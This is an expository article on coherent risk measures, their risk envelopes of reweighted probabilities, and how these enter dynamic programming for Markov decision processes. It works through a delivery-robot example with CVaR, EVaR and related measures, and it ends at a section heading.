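# Risk Envelopes of Coherent Risk Measures and Dynamic Programming in Markov Decision Processes

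## What are a Markov decision process and a coherent risk measure?

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It dates from operations research in the 1950s and now underlies much of robot planning and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from the results of its own actions. A coherent risk measure, a concept from finance, is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number, subject to four conditions that keep the number sensible. The usual goal in a Markov decision process is the lowest average cost. Someone who worries about rare disasters can replace the average with a coherent risk measure, but must then check whether the standard methods for solving the process still work.

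### Decisions in sequence

At each step the decision maker sees the current state $s$, picks an action $a$, pays a cost $c(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. There are finitely many states and actions. The word "Markov" refers to the form of $P$: the next state depends on the present state and action only, however the decision maker got there. The process stops after a fixed number of steps $H$, the horizon, or it runs forever. If it runs forever, a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, which keeps the total finite:

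$$Z = \sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t).$$

This total is a random variable, because the sequence of states is random.

A policy is a rule for picking actions. A history-dependent policy may use everything the decision maker has seen and done so far. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. A history-dependent policy can require a record of the entire past, which makes it hard to store and deploy (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

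The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected total cost of starting there and following the policy. The optimal value function $V(s)$ is the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves from $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \min_a \Big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V(s') \Big\}.$$

Suppose a delivery robot at a junction must choose between two routes. The long route costs 15 for certain. The shortcut costs nothing to enter, but the robot then arrives on time with probability 0.7 (cost 0), is delayed with probability 0.2 (cost 10) or crashes with probability 0.1 (cost 100). The trip then ends, so no discounting is needed. The three possible next states have values 0, 10 and 100, so the shortcut has an expected cost of $0.7 \cdot 0 + 0.2 \cdot 10 + 0.1 \cdot 100 = 12$. This is less than 15, so the best action is the shortcut and the value of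 the junction is 12.

Dynamic programming solves every such problem with a finite horizon this way, from the last step back to the first. With an infinite horizon, one can start from any guess at $V$, substitute it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state, the results differ by at most $\gamma d$, so the iteration converges to a single solution. Grand-Clément proves that a stationary policy which takes a minimising action in every state is then optimal from every starting state, even among history-dependent policies. To see why, suppose another policy uses any rule for one step and incurs cost $V(s')$ from then on. Its expected cost is an average of the bracketed quantity over actions, so it is at least the minimum. Repeating this argument over more steps moves the $V$ term further into the future, where discounting makes it negligible.

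All of this works because averaging in stages gives the same result as averaging over all the outcomes at once. Suppose a crash costs 50 or 150 with equal chance, instead of a flat 100. The expected cost is 12 whether we average over all the outcomes at once or first average the crash cost to get 100 and then average over the three next states. The single number $V(s')$ can therefore stand for everything that might happen after $s'$. Most risk measures lack this property, so the risk of the total cost generally differs from a risk assessed step by step.

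### What an average leaves out

The mean of 12 is a good summary for a company that sends out thousands of robots and pays for the repairs, but a poor one for anybody who depends on a single trip, because it doesn't show that one trip in ten ends in a crash. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. They add that judging every plan by its worst outcome is no better, since a car that must never crash would never leave the garage. One can also raise the cost assigned to a crash until the average leads to acceptable decisions, but Majumdar and Pavone warn that this easily becomes "cost function hacking" and that careless shaping of the costs can make a robot behave irrationally.

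Two common measures look at the costly end of the distribution instead. Both use a risk level $\alpha$ in $(0,1]$, the fraction of worst outcomes that matters. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the lowest threshold that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : \mathbb{P}(Z > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

For the shortcut at $\alpha = 0.2$ it is 10, because the cost exceeds 10 with probability 0.1 and exceeds 0 with probability 0.3.

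Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst $\alpha$ fraction of outcomes. For the worst 20% of trips, the crashes supply half of the probability at a cost of 100. The other half has to come from the delays, at a cost of 10:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}(Z) = \frac{0.1 \cdot 100 + 0.1 \cdot 10}{0.2} = 55.$$

The calculation uses only half of the probability of a delay. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) stress this splitting in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* because it is easy to get wrong. Averaging all outcomes that cost at least the VaR gives 40, and averaging only those that cost more gives 100, but these are the averages of the worst 30% and the worst 10%, not the CVaR at the chosen level.

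Acerbi and Tasche (2002) show in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the average of all costs at or above the VaR is not a coherent measure, and that it can jump when $\alpha$ changes slightly. For the shortcut, this average is 40 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100 for $\alpha$ just below 0.1. CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, changes continuously with $\alpha$ and is coherent for every distribution with a finite average loss. The average of the worst $\alpha$ share of independently drawn costs converges to the CVaR as the number of draws grows.

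An equivalent formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, avoids sorting altogether:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_t \Big\{ t + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - t,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

For the shortcut the minimum lies at $t = 10$, the VaR, where the formula gives $10 + (0.1 \cdot 90)/0.2 = 55$.

At $\alpha = 1$ the CVaR is the mean, 12, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ or below it is the worst cost, 100. The long way round has a CVaR of 15 at every level, since its cost is certain. So even a mildly cautious decision maker who uses CVaR, with $\alpha$ just below 0.8, takes the long way, as does one with any smaller $\alpha$.

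### Four conditions

CVaR is one choice among many, and one would like to know which choices are reasonable. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, answered with four properties, and gave the name "coherent" to any measure that has all of them. Majumdar and Pavone offer a helpful way to read the properties. Suppose the costs are in money, and a certification agency demands a deposit $\rho(Z)$ before it lets a robot with uncertain cost $Z$ operate. The risk measure $\rho$ is then the agency's rule for setting the deposit, and it should satisfy:

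1. *Monotonicity.* If $Z \le W$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(W)$. This forbids a larger deposit for a robot that never costs more than its rival, whatever happens.
2. *Translation invariance.* For any constant $b$, $\rho(Z + b) = \rho(Z) + b$. This forbids counting a certain cost at anything other than its face value.
3. *Positive homogeneity.* For any $\lambda \ge 0$, $\rho(\lambda Z) = \lambda \rho(Z)$. This forbids a deposit that depends on whether the agency counts in dollars or cents.
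4. *Subadditivity.* $\rho(Z + W) \le \rho(Z) + \rho(W)$. This forbids charging more for two risks together than for the same two apart.

Many papers replace subadditivity with convexity, $\rho(\lambda Z + (1-\lambda) W) \le \lambda \rho(Z) + (1-\lambda)\rho(W)$ for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The two conditions are equivalent under positive homogeneity. Applying subadditivity to $\lambda Z$ and $(1-\lambda)W$ gives convexity, and doubling both sides of the convexity inequality at $\lambda = \tfrac12$ gives subadditivity.

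The mean, the worst case, CVaR and any weighted average of coherent measures are all coherent. Every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expected cost over some set of reweighted probabilities, which makes coherence useful for planning as well as for setting deposits.

Variance is not a coherent risk measure. It violates monotonicity, because the shortcut never costs more than 100 but has variance 876, while a certain cost of 100 has variance 0. Adding a constant to a cost leaves its variance unchanged, which violates translation invariance. Doubling a random cost $Z$ quadruples its variance, which violates positive homogeneity. This also violates subadditivity, because the variance of $Z + Z$ is more than twice the variance of $Z$.

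Adding the mean to the variance restores translation invariance but not monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone list translation invariance as a failure here too, but adding a constant to the cost raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged. In their example, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four outcomes. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.4375 for the second, so a robot that minimises this score picks the second. With the standard deviation in place of the variance, the scores are about 3.62 and 3.58, and the robot still picks the second.

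VaR satisfies the first three conditions but not subadditivity. For example, suppose two independent robots each cost 100 with probability 0.15 and nothing otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.2$, each has a VaR of 0, because 0.15 is below 0.2. The probability that at least one of them costs 100 is about 0.28, so the VaR of the pair is 100. An agency that used VaR would therefore require no deposit for either robot alone but 100 for both. Under CVaR, the deposits are 75 for each robot alone and about 111 for the pair.

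Apart from its problem with subadditivity, VaR has the defect that it does not measure how bad the bad outcomes are. If a crash on the shortcut cost a million, the VaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ would still be 10. Sarykalin and colleagues think this is sometimes an advantage. Extreme losses are hard to estimate, and the errors affect any measure that depends on them, so VaR can do better than CVaR on new data when the model of the tail is poor. The statistical point seems right, and it also applies to any decision process whose rare transitions are estimated from a handful of observations. Majumdar and Pavone report that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, nevertheless replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk in 2014.

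The conditions are open to dispute. Subadditivity makes sense when one could run the two robots separately, but Majumdar and Pavone doubt that it means much for a humanoid robot whose cost is the sum of its torso tilt and gaze error, because the robot cannot perform one of those tasks without the other. Positive homogeneity excludes the view that a loss ten times as large is more than ten times as bad. People who hold that view can drop the condition and keep convexity. They can then use the entropic risk measure $\tfrac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\theta Z}]$, with $\theta > 0$, which is not coherent but which control engineers have long used.

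### Costs, rewards and levels

Outcomes here are costs, so lower is better, and a smaller $\alpha$ means more caution. Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015) use the same convention in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, and *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) also minimises costs. Much of the literature uses other conventions, which often causes mistakes. Sarykalin and colleagues work with losses but write the level as a confidence, so their level of 0.8 corresponds to $\alpha = 0.2$ here. Grand-Clément maximises rewards and averages the smallest $\alpha$ fraction of them. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also uses rewards, but its level 0 is the mean and its level 1 is the worst case.

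Converting from rewards means setting the cost to minus the reward and changing the sign of the result. Maxima become minima, and convexity becomes concavity. The shortcut's CVaR of 55 becomes $-55$, at level 0.2 in Grand-Clément's convention and level 0.8 in the epistemic-uncertainty paper's. If a paper's convention is unclear, the quickest check is to find the level at which its CVaR reduces to the mean.

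## Why is every coherent risk measure a worst-case expectation over a set of densities?

The CVaR of the robot's shortcut at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 55, which is also the mean cost under different probabilities. If the probability of a crash rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and that of a delay from 0.2 to 0.5, the probability of an on-time arrival falls to 0 and the mean cost becomes $0.5 \cdot 100 + 0.5 \cdot 10 = 55$. This change multiplies the probability of a crash by 5, a delay by 2.5 and an on-time arrival by 0, and a list of such factors is called a density.

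In general, suppose there are $K$ possible outcomes with positive probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$. A density is a list $\xi = (\xi_1,\dots,\xi_K)$ of non-negative numbers with $\mathbb{E}[\xi] = \sum_k p_k \xi_k = 1$. Multiplying each $p_k$ by $\xi_k$ therefore gives new probabilities that sum to one. The mean of the cost $Z$ under these probabilities is $\mathbb{E}[\xi Z] = \sum_k p_k \xi_k Z_k$.

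The representation theorem for finitely many outcomes is then as follows. A risk measure $\rho$ is coherent if and only if there is a non-empty, convex and compact (closed and bounded) set $\mathcal{U}$ of densities such that, for every cost $Z$,

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{\xi \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}[\xi Z].$$

Each coherent risk measure has exactly one such set, its risk envelope $\mathcal{U}$. The worst case can be pictured as an adversary who sees the cost and then picks the density in $\mathcal{U}$ that maximizes the expected cost. Choosing a coherent risk measure therefore means choosing which densities the adversary can pick from.

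Artzner and colleagues proved a version of the theorem when they introduced coherence, and Ang, Sun and Yao (2018), in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, trace an earlier version to the statistician Peter Huber's work of 1981. The term "risk envelope" came later, in a working paper written in December 2002, Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin's *Deviation Measures in Risk Analysis and Optimization* (2003), which became the journal article *Generalized deviations in risk analysis* (2006). Rockafellar and colleagues were mainly describing deviation measures, such as the standard deviation, which measure how far a quantity strays from its mean. Their envelopes had to contain the constant 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and could have members with negative values. The usage here follows Rockafellar (2007), *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*,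 which allows only non-negative densities and doesn't require the envelope to include 1.

### How the four conditions produce the set

The maximum of $\mathbb{E}[\xi Z]$ over any such set of densities $\xi$ is a coherent risk measure of the cost $Z$. If $Z \le W$ in every outcome, then $\mathbb{E}[\xi Z] \le \mathbb{E}[\xi W]$ for every density, because $\xi$ is non-negative, so the maximum for $Z$ is no larger than the maximum for $W$. Adding a constant $b$ to the cost adds $b\,\mathbb{E}[\xi] = b$ to every mean, and multiplying the cost by $\lambda \ge 0$ multiplies every mean by $\lambda$, so the maximum changes in the same way. The measure is subadditive because a density that maximizes the mean of $Z + W$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\xi Z] + \mathbb{E}[\xi W]$, and each term is at most its own maximum over the set.

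The converse is harder to prove, and the proof uses convex duality. Ruszczyński and Shapiro's *Optimization of Risk Measures* arranges it to show what each condition contributes. For now, let $\xi$ be any list of $K$ numbers, with any signs and any mean.

Convexity gives the basic form. The points on or above the graph of a convex function form a convex set, so at every point of the graph some plane touches the graph and nowhere rises above it. Every linear function of $Z$ has the form $\mathbb{E}[\xi Z]$ for some $\xi$, so the plane is the graph of $\mathbb{E}[\xi Z] - a$ for some number $a$. For a given $\xi$, the plane stays below $\rho$ only if $a$ is at least

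$$\rho^*(\xi) = \sup_Z \big\{ \mathbb{E}[\xi Z] - \rho(Z) \big\},$$

which is infinite if no plane with that slope stays below. Since a touching plane exists at every $Z$,

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{\xi} \big\{ \mathbb{E}[\xi Z] - \rho^*(\xi) \big\}.$$

This is the Fenchel–Moreau theorem of convex analysis, in the simple case of a finite-valued function of finitely many variables. The function $\rho^*$ is the adversary's penalty for using $\xi$.

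Monotonicity rules out negative factors. Suppose $\xi_k < 0$ for some outcome $k$, and consider a cost $Z$ that equals $-t$ in that outcome and 0 in all others, with $t > 0$. This cost is never above zero, so its risk is at most $\rho(0)$. But $\mathbb{E}[\xi Z] = -t\,p_k\xi_k$ grows without limit as $t$ increases. The penalty for $\xi$ is therefore infinite, so the adversary never uses $\xi$.

Translation invariance fixes the mean of $\xi$ at one. For a constant cost $b$ it gives $\rho(b) = \rho(0) + b$, so

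$$\mathbb{E}[\xi b] - \rho(b) = b\,(\mathbb{E}[\xi] - 1) - \rho(0).$$

If $\mathbb{E}[\xi] \neq 1$, a large positive or negative $b$ makes this arbitrarily large, so the penalty is again infinite. The penalty can therefore be finite only if $\xi$ is a density.

Positive homogeneity turns the penalty into a hard limit. It implies $\rho(0) = 0$ and, for $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\xi (\lambda Z)] - \rho(\lambda Z) = \lambda \big( \mathbb{E}[\xi Z] - \rho(Z) \big).$$

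If the right-hand side is positive for even one cost $Z$, scaling that cost up makes the penalty infinite. If it is positive for none, the largest value is 0, which $Z = 0$ attains. So each density is either free or forbidden, and the free ones form the envelope

$$\mathcal{U} = \{ \xi \text{ a density} : \mathbb{E}[\xi Z] \le \rho(Z) \text{ for every } Z \}.$$

Each inequality in this definition describes a closed half-space, so $\mathcal{U}$ is closed and convex. It is bounded because no density exceeds $1/p_k$ in outcome $k$. It is also the only compact convex set that represents the risk measure. If two such sets differ, one contains a point outside the other. Some plane separates that point from the other set, and the plane's normal vector gives a cost for which the two maxima differ.

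The representation changes or fails when a measure lacks one of the conditions. The mean plus the variance, for example, is convex but not monotone. Ruszczyński and Shapiro calculate its penalty as $\tfrac14 \mathrm{Var}(\xi)$ for every $\xi$ with mean one, including those that take negative values. For the controller that costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, the maximising $\xi$ is $-2$ in the outcome that costs 1, so a small increase in that cost lowers the score. VaR is not convex, so it has no representation as a maximum, even if $\xi$ can be negative.

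### Keeping the penalty

People who reject positive homogeneity can stop one step earlier. A measure that satisfies the other conditions, with convexity in place of subadditivity, is a convex risk measure, and its representation keeps the penalty:

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{\xi} \big\{ \mathbb{E}[\xi Z] - \rho^*(\xi) \big\}, \quad \xi \text{ a density}.$$

If $\rho(0) = 0$, the smallest penalty is zero. Rockafellar calls choosing a plain envelope "rather black and white", because a density either counts fully or not at all, whereas a penalty allows degrees of concern.

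The standard example is the entropic risk measure $\tfrac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta Z}]$. Its penalty is $\tfrac1\theta \mathbb{E}[\xi\log\xi]$, where $\mathbb{E}[\xi \log \xi]$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones. This quantity is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. To verify the penalty, let $\xi^* = e^{\theta Z}/\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta Z}]$, which is a density. Substituting $\log \xi^* = \theta Z - \log \mathbb{E}[e^{\theta Z}]$ and rearranging gives, for every density $\xi$,

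$$\mathbb{E}[\xi Z] - \tfrac1\theta\mathbb{E}[\xi\log\xi] = \tfrac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta Z}] - \tfrac1\theta \mathbb{E}\big[\xi\log(\xi/\xi^*)\big].$$

The last expectation is the divergence of $\xi$ from $\xi^*$, so it is never negative and equals zero at $\xi = \xi^*$. The maximum over $\xi$ is therefore the entropic risk. The adversary attains it by choosing $\xi^*$, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with its cost.

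Suppose $\theta = 1$ and a failure with probability 0.1 costs 1. The adversary raises the probability of failure to about 0.23, and the risk is 0.16. If the failure costs 10 instead, the same penalty is small compared with the possible gain, so the adversary raises the probability to 0.9996. The risk is then 7.70, far more than ten times 0.16. Under an envelope, by contrast, the adversary's best density stays the same when all costs grow tenfold. Anyone who uses the entropic measure therefore has to choose $\theta$ with the units of cost in mind.

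### The envelopes of the standard measures

The envelope contains only $\xi = 1$ for the plain expectation and every density for the worst case, so in the worst case the adversary can put all the probability on the worst outcome. The other common coherent measures lie between these two.

CVaR at level $\alpha$ puts a ceiling on the factors:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\xi \text{ a density} : \xi \le 1/\alpha\}.$$

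Ang and colleagues derive this from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For any such density and any number $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\xi Z] = t + \mathbb{E}[\xi (Z - t)] \le t + \tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-t,0)],$$

because replacing $Z - t$ by its positive part and $\xi$ by its ceiling can only raise the value. The smallest right-hand side over all $t$ is the CVaR, so no density in the set gives more. One density does reach it. Let $\xi$ be $1/\alpha$ for costs above the VaR, 0 for costs below it, and at the VaR itself whatever brings the mean of $\xi$ to one. For the shortcut this gives the factors 5, 2.5 and 0 from before. Rockafellar's tutorial also prints the ceiling as $1/\alpha$, but its $\alpha$ is a confidence level, for which the ceiling should be $1/(1-\alpha)$, as Ang and colleagues have it.

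EVaR, the entropic value-at-risk, limits the divergence instead of each factor:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\xi \text{ a density} : \mathbb{E}[\xi\log\xi] \le \log(1/\alpha)\}.$$

According to *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2017), Ahmadi-Javid introduced the measure in 2011 and 2012. Its other formula, which *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) sets beside the envelope, needs only a search over one number:

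$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \inf_{t>0} \tfrac1t\big(\log\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] + \log(1/\alpha)\big).$$

The two agree because of the entropic calculation above, which gives $\mathbb{E}[\xi Z] \le \tfrac1t\log\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] + \tfrac1t\mathbb{E}[\xi\log\xi]$ when $t$ replaces $\theta$. Since the divergence is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$, the right-hand side is at most the expression in the formula. Equality holds when the density proportional to $e^{tZ}$ has a divergence of exactly $\log(1/\alpha)$. If the highest-cost outcome has a probability of $\alpha$ or more, no finite $t$ achieves this, and both sides equal the highest cost. Unlike the entropic measure, EVaR is positively homogeneous, because the best $t$ falls to a tenth when all costs grow tenfold.

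At the same level $\alpha$, the envelope of CVaR lies inside that of EVaR, because if $\xi$ never exceeds $1/\alpha$, then $\mathbb{E}[\xi\log\xi] \le \log(1/\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\xi] = \log(1/\alpha)$. The maximum over a larger envelope is at least as large, so the order expectation, CVaR, EVaR, worst case holds for every cost. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) uses this order as a scale of increasing caution. At $\alpha = 1$ both envelopes contain only the density 1, and once $\alpha$ is as small as the probability of the rarest outcome, both contain every density.

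In 2020, Pichler and Schlotter joined CVaR and EVaR into one family, which *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) reviews and extends. The family limits the Rényi divergence of order $q$, $\tfrac{1}{q-1}\log\mathbb{E}[\xi^q]$, to at most $\log(1/\alpha)$. As $q$ approaches 1, the divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the measure becomes EVaR. As $q$ goes to infinity, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest value of $\xi$ and the measure becomes CVaR. At $q = 2$, the condition is $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2] \le 1/\alpha$.

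Mean-semideviation is the mean plus a weight $\kappa$ times the average excess over the mean, $\mathbb{E}[Z] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z], 0)]$. To find its envelope, write the average excess as the maximum of $\mathbb{E}[\zeta(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z])]$ over all $\zeta$ between 0 and 1, since the best $\zeta$ is 1 where the cost is above its mean and 0 where it is below. This expectation equals $\mathbb{E}[(\zeta - \mathbb{E}[\zeta])Z]$, so the measure is the maximum of $\mathbb{E}[\xi Z]$ over

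$$\xi = 1 + \kappa(\zeta - \mathbb{E}[\zeta]).$$

These are exactly the $\xi$ with mean one whose highest and lowest values differ by at most $\kappa$. If $\kappa \le 1$, none of them can be negative and the measure is coherent. A larger weight can break monotonicity. Ang and colleagues give an example for the version that uses the root mean square of the excess instead of its average. Their cost is $-1$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Since this cost is never positive, monotonicity requires a risk of at most 0, but the measure gives $p(\kappa\sqrt{1-p} - 1)$, which is positive for $\kappa > 1$ and small enough $p$.

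The simplest test case is a cost of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. For this cost the risk equals the highest probability that the adversary can give to the bad outcome. At $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR allows a factor of 5 and so a probability of 0.5. Under EVaR the adversary can go up to the $q$ that solves

$$q\log\frac{q}{0.1} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.9} = \log 5,$$

which is about 0.86, a factor of more than 8. EVaR permits this because it limits an average over all the outcomes, whereas CVaR limits every factor separately. The worst case allows the full factor of 10. The table adds the other measures and the shortcut.

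| Measure | Condition on the density | Highest probability of the bad outcome | Risk of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | $\xi = 1$ | 0.1 | 12 |
| Mean-semideviation, $\kappa = 1$ | highest and lowest $\xi$ differ by at most 1 | 0.19 | 20.8 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\xi \le 5$ | 0.5 | 55 |
| Rényi order 2, $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2] \le 5$ | 0.7 | 71.2 |
| EVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\mathbb{E}[\xi\log\xi] \le \log 5$ | 0.86 | 86.8 |
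| Worst case | none | 1 | 100 |

The same $\alpha$ therefore gives quite different degrees of caution under CVaR and EVaR. At $\alpha = 0.2$, EVaR already gives the shortcut almost the same risk as a certain crash. Someone who switches from CVaR to EVaR should probably raise $\alpha$ as well.

### Coherent but careless

The four conditions don't require a coherent measure to be cautious. Rockafellar's example is a measure that depends on only one outcome. For the robot, it could be "the cost if the trip goes well", which gives the shortcut a value of 0. This measure is coherent because its envelope contains a single density, equal to $1/0.7$ for an arrival on time and 0 otherwise.

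If the envelope contains the density 1, the risk is never below the mean, but it can equal the mean even for a cost that varies. In an example by Ang and colleagues, three outcomes are equally likely and the envelope is the line segment of densities from $(1,1,1)$ to $(\tfrac34,\tfrac32,\tfrac34)$. A cost of $-1$, 0 and 1 in the three outcomes, respectively, has mean 0 and risk 0, because every density in the envelope gives the first and third outcomes equal weight. Ang and colleagues prove that, with finitely many outcomes, the risk exceeds the mean for every varying cost exactly when 1 lies in the interior of the envelope relative to the set of all densities. This means that the envelope contains every density close enough to 1.

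With finitely many outcomes, law invariance, the requirement that the risk depend only on the probability distribution of the cost, may not exclude the careless measures. Suppose the outcomes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. No two different sets of these outcomes have the same total probability, so two costs with the same distribution must be the same cost. Every measure on these outcomes is therefore law-invariant, including the one that depends only on the cost when the arrival is on time.

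Kusuoka showed that, with a continuous range of outcomes, every law-invariant coherent measure is a maximum of weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, so it never falls below the mean. *Risk Forms* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2018) extends this representation to all distributions, including discrete ones. It applies one measure to all the probability distributions on an uncountable space and requires that if $\mathbb{E}[\max(Z - \eta, 0)]$ is no larger for one cost than for another at every threshold $\eta$, then the first cost's risk is no larger either. The set of weighted averages is then the same for every distribution, which suits a Markov decision process, where the distribution changes with the state and the action.

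### Combining envelopes

New risk measures are often built by combining existing ones, and the envelopes show the effect of the combination. Ang and colleagues prove three rules for combining two measures, which also hold for more than two.

The envelope of a weighted average of two coherent risk measures consists of the same weighted averages of their densities, taking one density from each envelope. For example, a planner who minimises half the mean plus half the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ faces an adversary whose factors lie between 0.5 and 3. Under CVaR alone, the factors could be as high as 5, and the adversary could ignore some outcomes by giving them a factor of 0. Under the mixed measure, the shortcut has a risk of 33.5.

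The envelope of the maximum of two coherent risk measures consists of the union of their envelopes and all weighted averages of densities in that union. The averages are needed to make the set convex, but they don't change the worst-case expectation. The expectation is linear in $\xi$, so its value at an average of two densities is at most the larger of its values at those two.

Intersection is less obvious. One might guess that it corresponds to the smaller of the two measures, but that is generally not convex and so not coherent. The intersection gives

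$$\rho(Z) = \inf\{\rho_1(Z_1) + \rho_2(Z_2) : Z_1 + Z_2 = Z\},$$

which is the largest coherent measure that never exceeds either $\rho_1$ or $\rho_2$. In terms of deposits, the operator of the robot may split the cost between two agencies in whatever way makes the total deposit lowest. With finitely many outcomes, the only requirement is that the two envelopes have a density in common.

Suppose one agency uses CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$, which allows factors up to 2, and rates the shortcut at 24. The other trusts only the crash statistics, so its adversary must keep the crash probability at 0.1 but may distribute the remaining 0.9 freely. Rockafellar calls measures of this kind distributed worst-case analysis. This agency assumes a delay whenever there is no crash, and rates the shortcut at $0.1\cdot100 + 0.9\cdot10 = 19$. An adversary bound by both sets of limits must give a crash probability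 0.1 and can give a delay at most 0.4, so the combined risk is 14, below both ratings. The agencies achieve this total if the CVaR agency covers the cost of delays for a deposit of 4 and the other covers the cost of crashes for a deposit of 10.

Ang and colleagues suggest unions of envelopes for more conservative measures and intersections for more aggressive ones, and mention earlier work in robust optimisation that intersected five such sets. Intersections seem more natural when each envelope expresses something known about the probabilities, because each piece of knowledge removes some of the adversary's options.

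### Infinitely many outcomes

If a cost $Z$ can take infinitely many values, we must decide which costs to allow. Rockafellar requires $\mathbb{E}[Z^2] < \infty$, while Ruszczyński and Shapiro require $\mathbb{E}[|Z|^r] < \infty$ for some $r \ge 1$. Each density $\xi$ must then satisfy $\mathbb{E}[\xi^q] < \infty$ with $1/r + 1/q = 1$, or be bounded if $r = 1$, so that $\mathbb{E}[\xi Z]$ is always finite.

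The step with the touching planes also requires the risk measure to be lower semicontinuous, meaning that if costs $Z_n$ converge to $Z$ and none of them has a risk above some number, then neither does $Z$. With finitely many outcomes this always holds, because a convex function with finite values is continuous there. Ruszczyński and Shapiro report that convexity and monotonicity also guarantee it in their infinite spaces, provided that the risk is finite for every admitted cost. Lower semicontinuity therefore has to be assumed separately only for measures that can be infinite, such as the worst case, which is infinite for a normally distributed cost.

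A coherent risk measure is finite for every cost exactly when its envelope is bounded, as *Risk Minimization, Regret Minimization and Progressive Hedging Algorithms* (2017) notes for costs with a finite mean square. Some density in the envelope then attains the maximum expected cost. If the envelope is unbounded, there may be only a supremum that no density attains. For example, a cost uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 has a worst case of 1, but every density gives it a mean below 1 because no density can put all the probability on a single point.

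Finite spaces also allow a larger weight $\kappa$ in mean-semideviation. If there are events of arbitrarily small probability, mean-semideviation is monotone only for $\kappa \le 1$. If every outcome has a probability of at least 0.1, as for the shortcut, it is monotone for $\kappa$ up to $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$. A single step of a finite Markov decision process has finitely many possible next states, so it also allows $\kappa$ above 1.

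## How do the transition probabilities limit the densities, and how is the worst one found?

In a Markov decision process, the chance outcome of a single step is the next state. After the decision maker takes action $a$ in state $s$, the cost $c(s,a)$ is certain, and only the value $V(s')$ of the next state depends on chance. A density therefore gives each next state $s'$ a factor $\xi(s')$, and the transition probabilities determine which factors average to one. The one-step envelope is

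$$\mathcal{U}(s,a) = \Big\{ \xi \ge 0 \;:\; \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\xi(s') = 1, \ \text{and } \xi \text{ satisfies the measure's own constraint} \Big\}.$$

For CVaR the measure's own constraint is $\xi(s') \le 1/\alpha$ for every next state. For EVaR it is $\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\xi(s')\log\xi(s') \le \log(1/\alpha)$. The risk of the step is the highest mean value that any density in the envelope gives:

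$$\max_{\xi \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V(s').$$

Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, call a maximisation of this form the inner problem. A planner has to solve one for every state and action at each step of dynamic programming, so it needs to be quick to solve. Nilim and El Ghaoui search over the new probabilities $q(s') = P(s'|s,a)\,\xi(s')$ instead of the densities. Grand-Clément does the same, describing the CVaR set as all distributions $q$ with $q(s') \le P(s'|s,a)/\alpha$, and the EVaR set as all distributions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P$ is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$.

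Discounting doesn't affect the worst density, because it multiplies every next-state value by the same $\gamma$. If a step's cost depends on the next state, one adds that cost to the next state's discounted value before maximising.

### What the transition probabilities rule out

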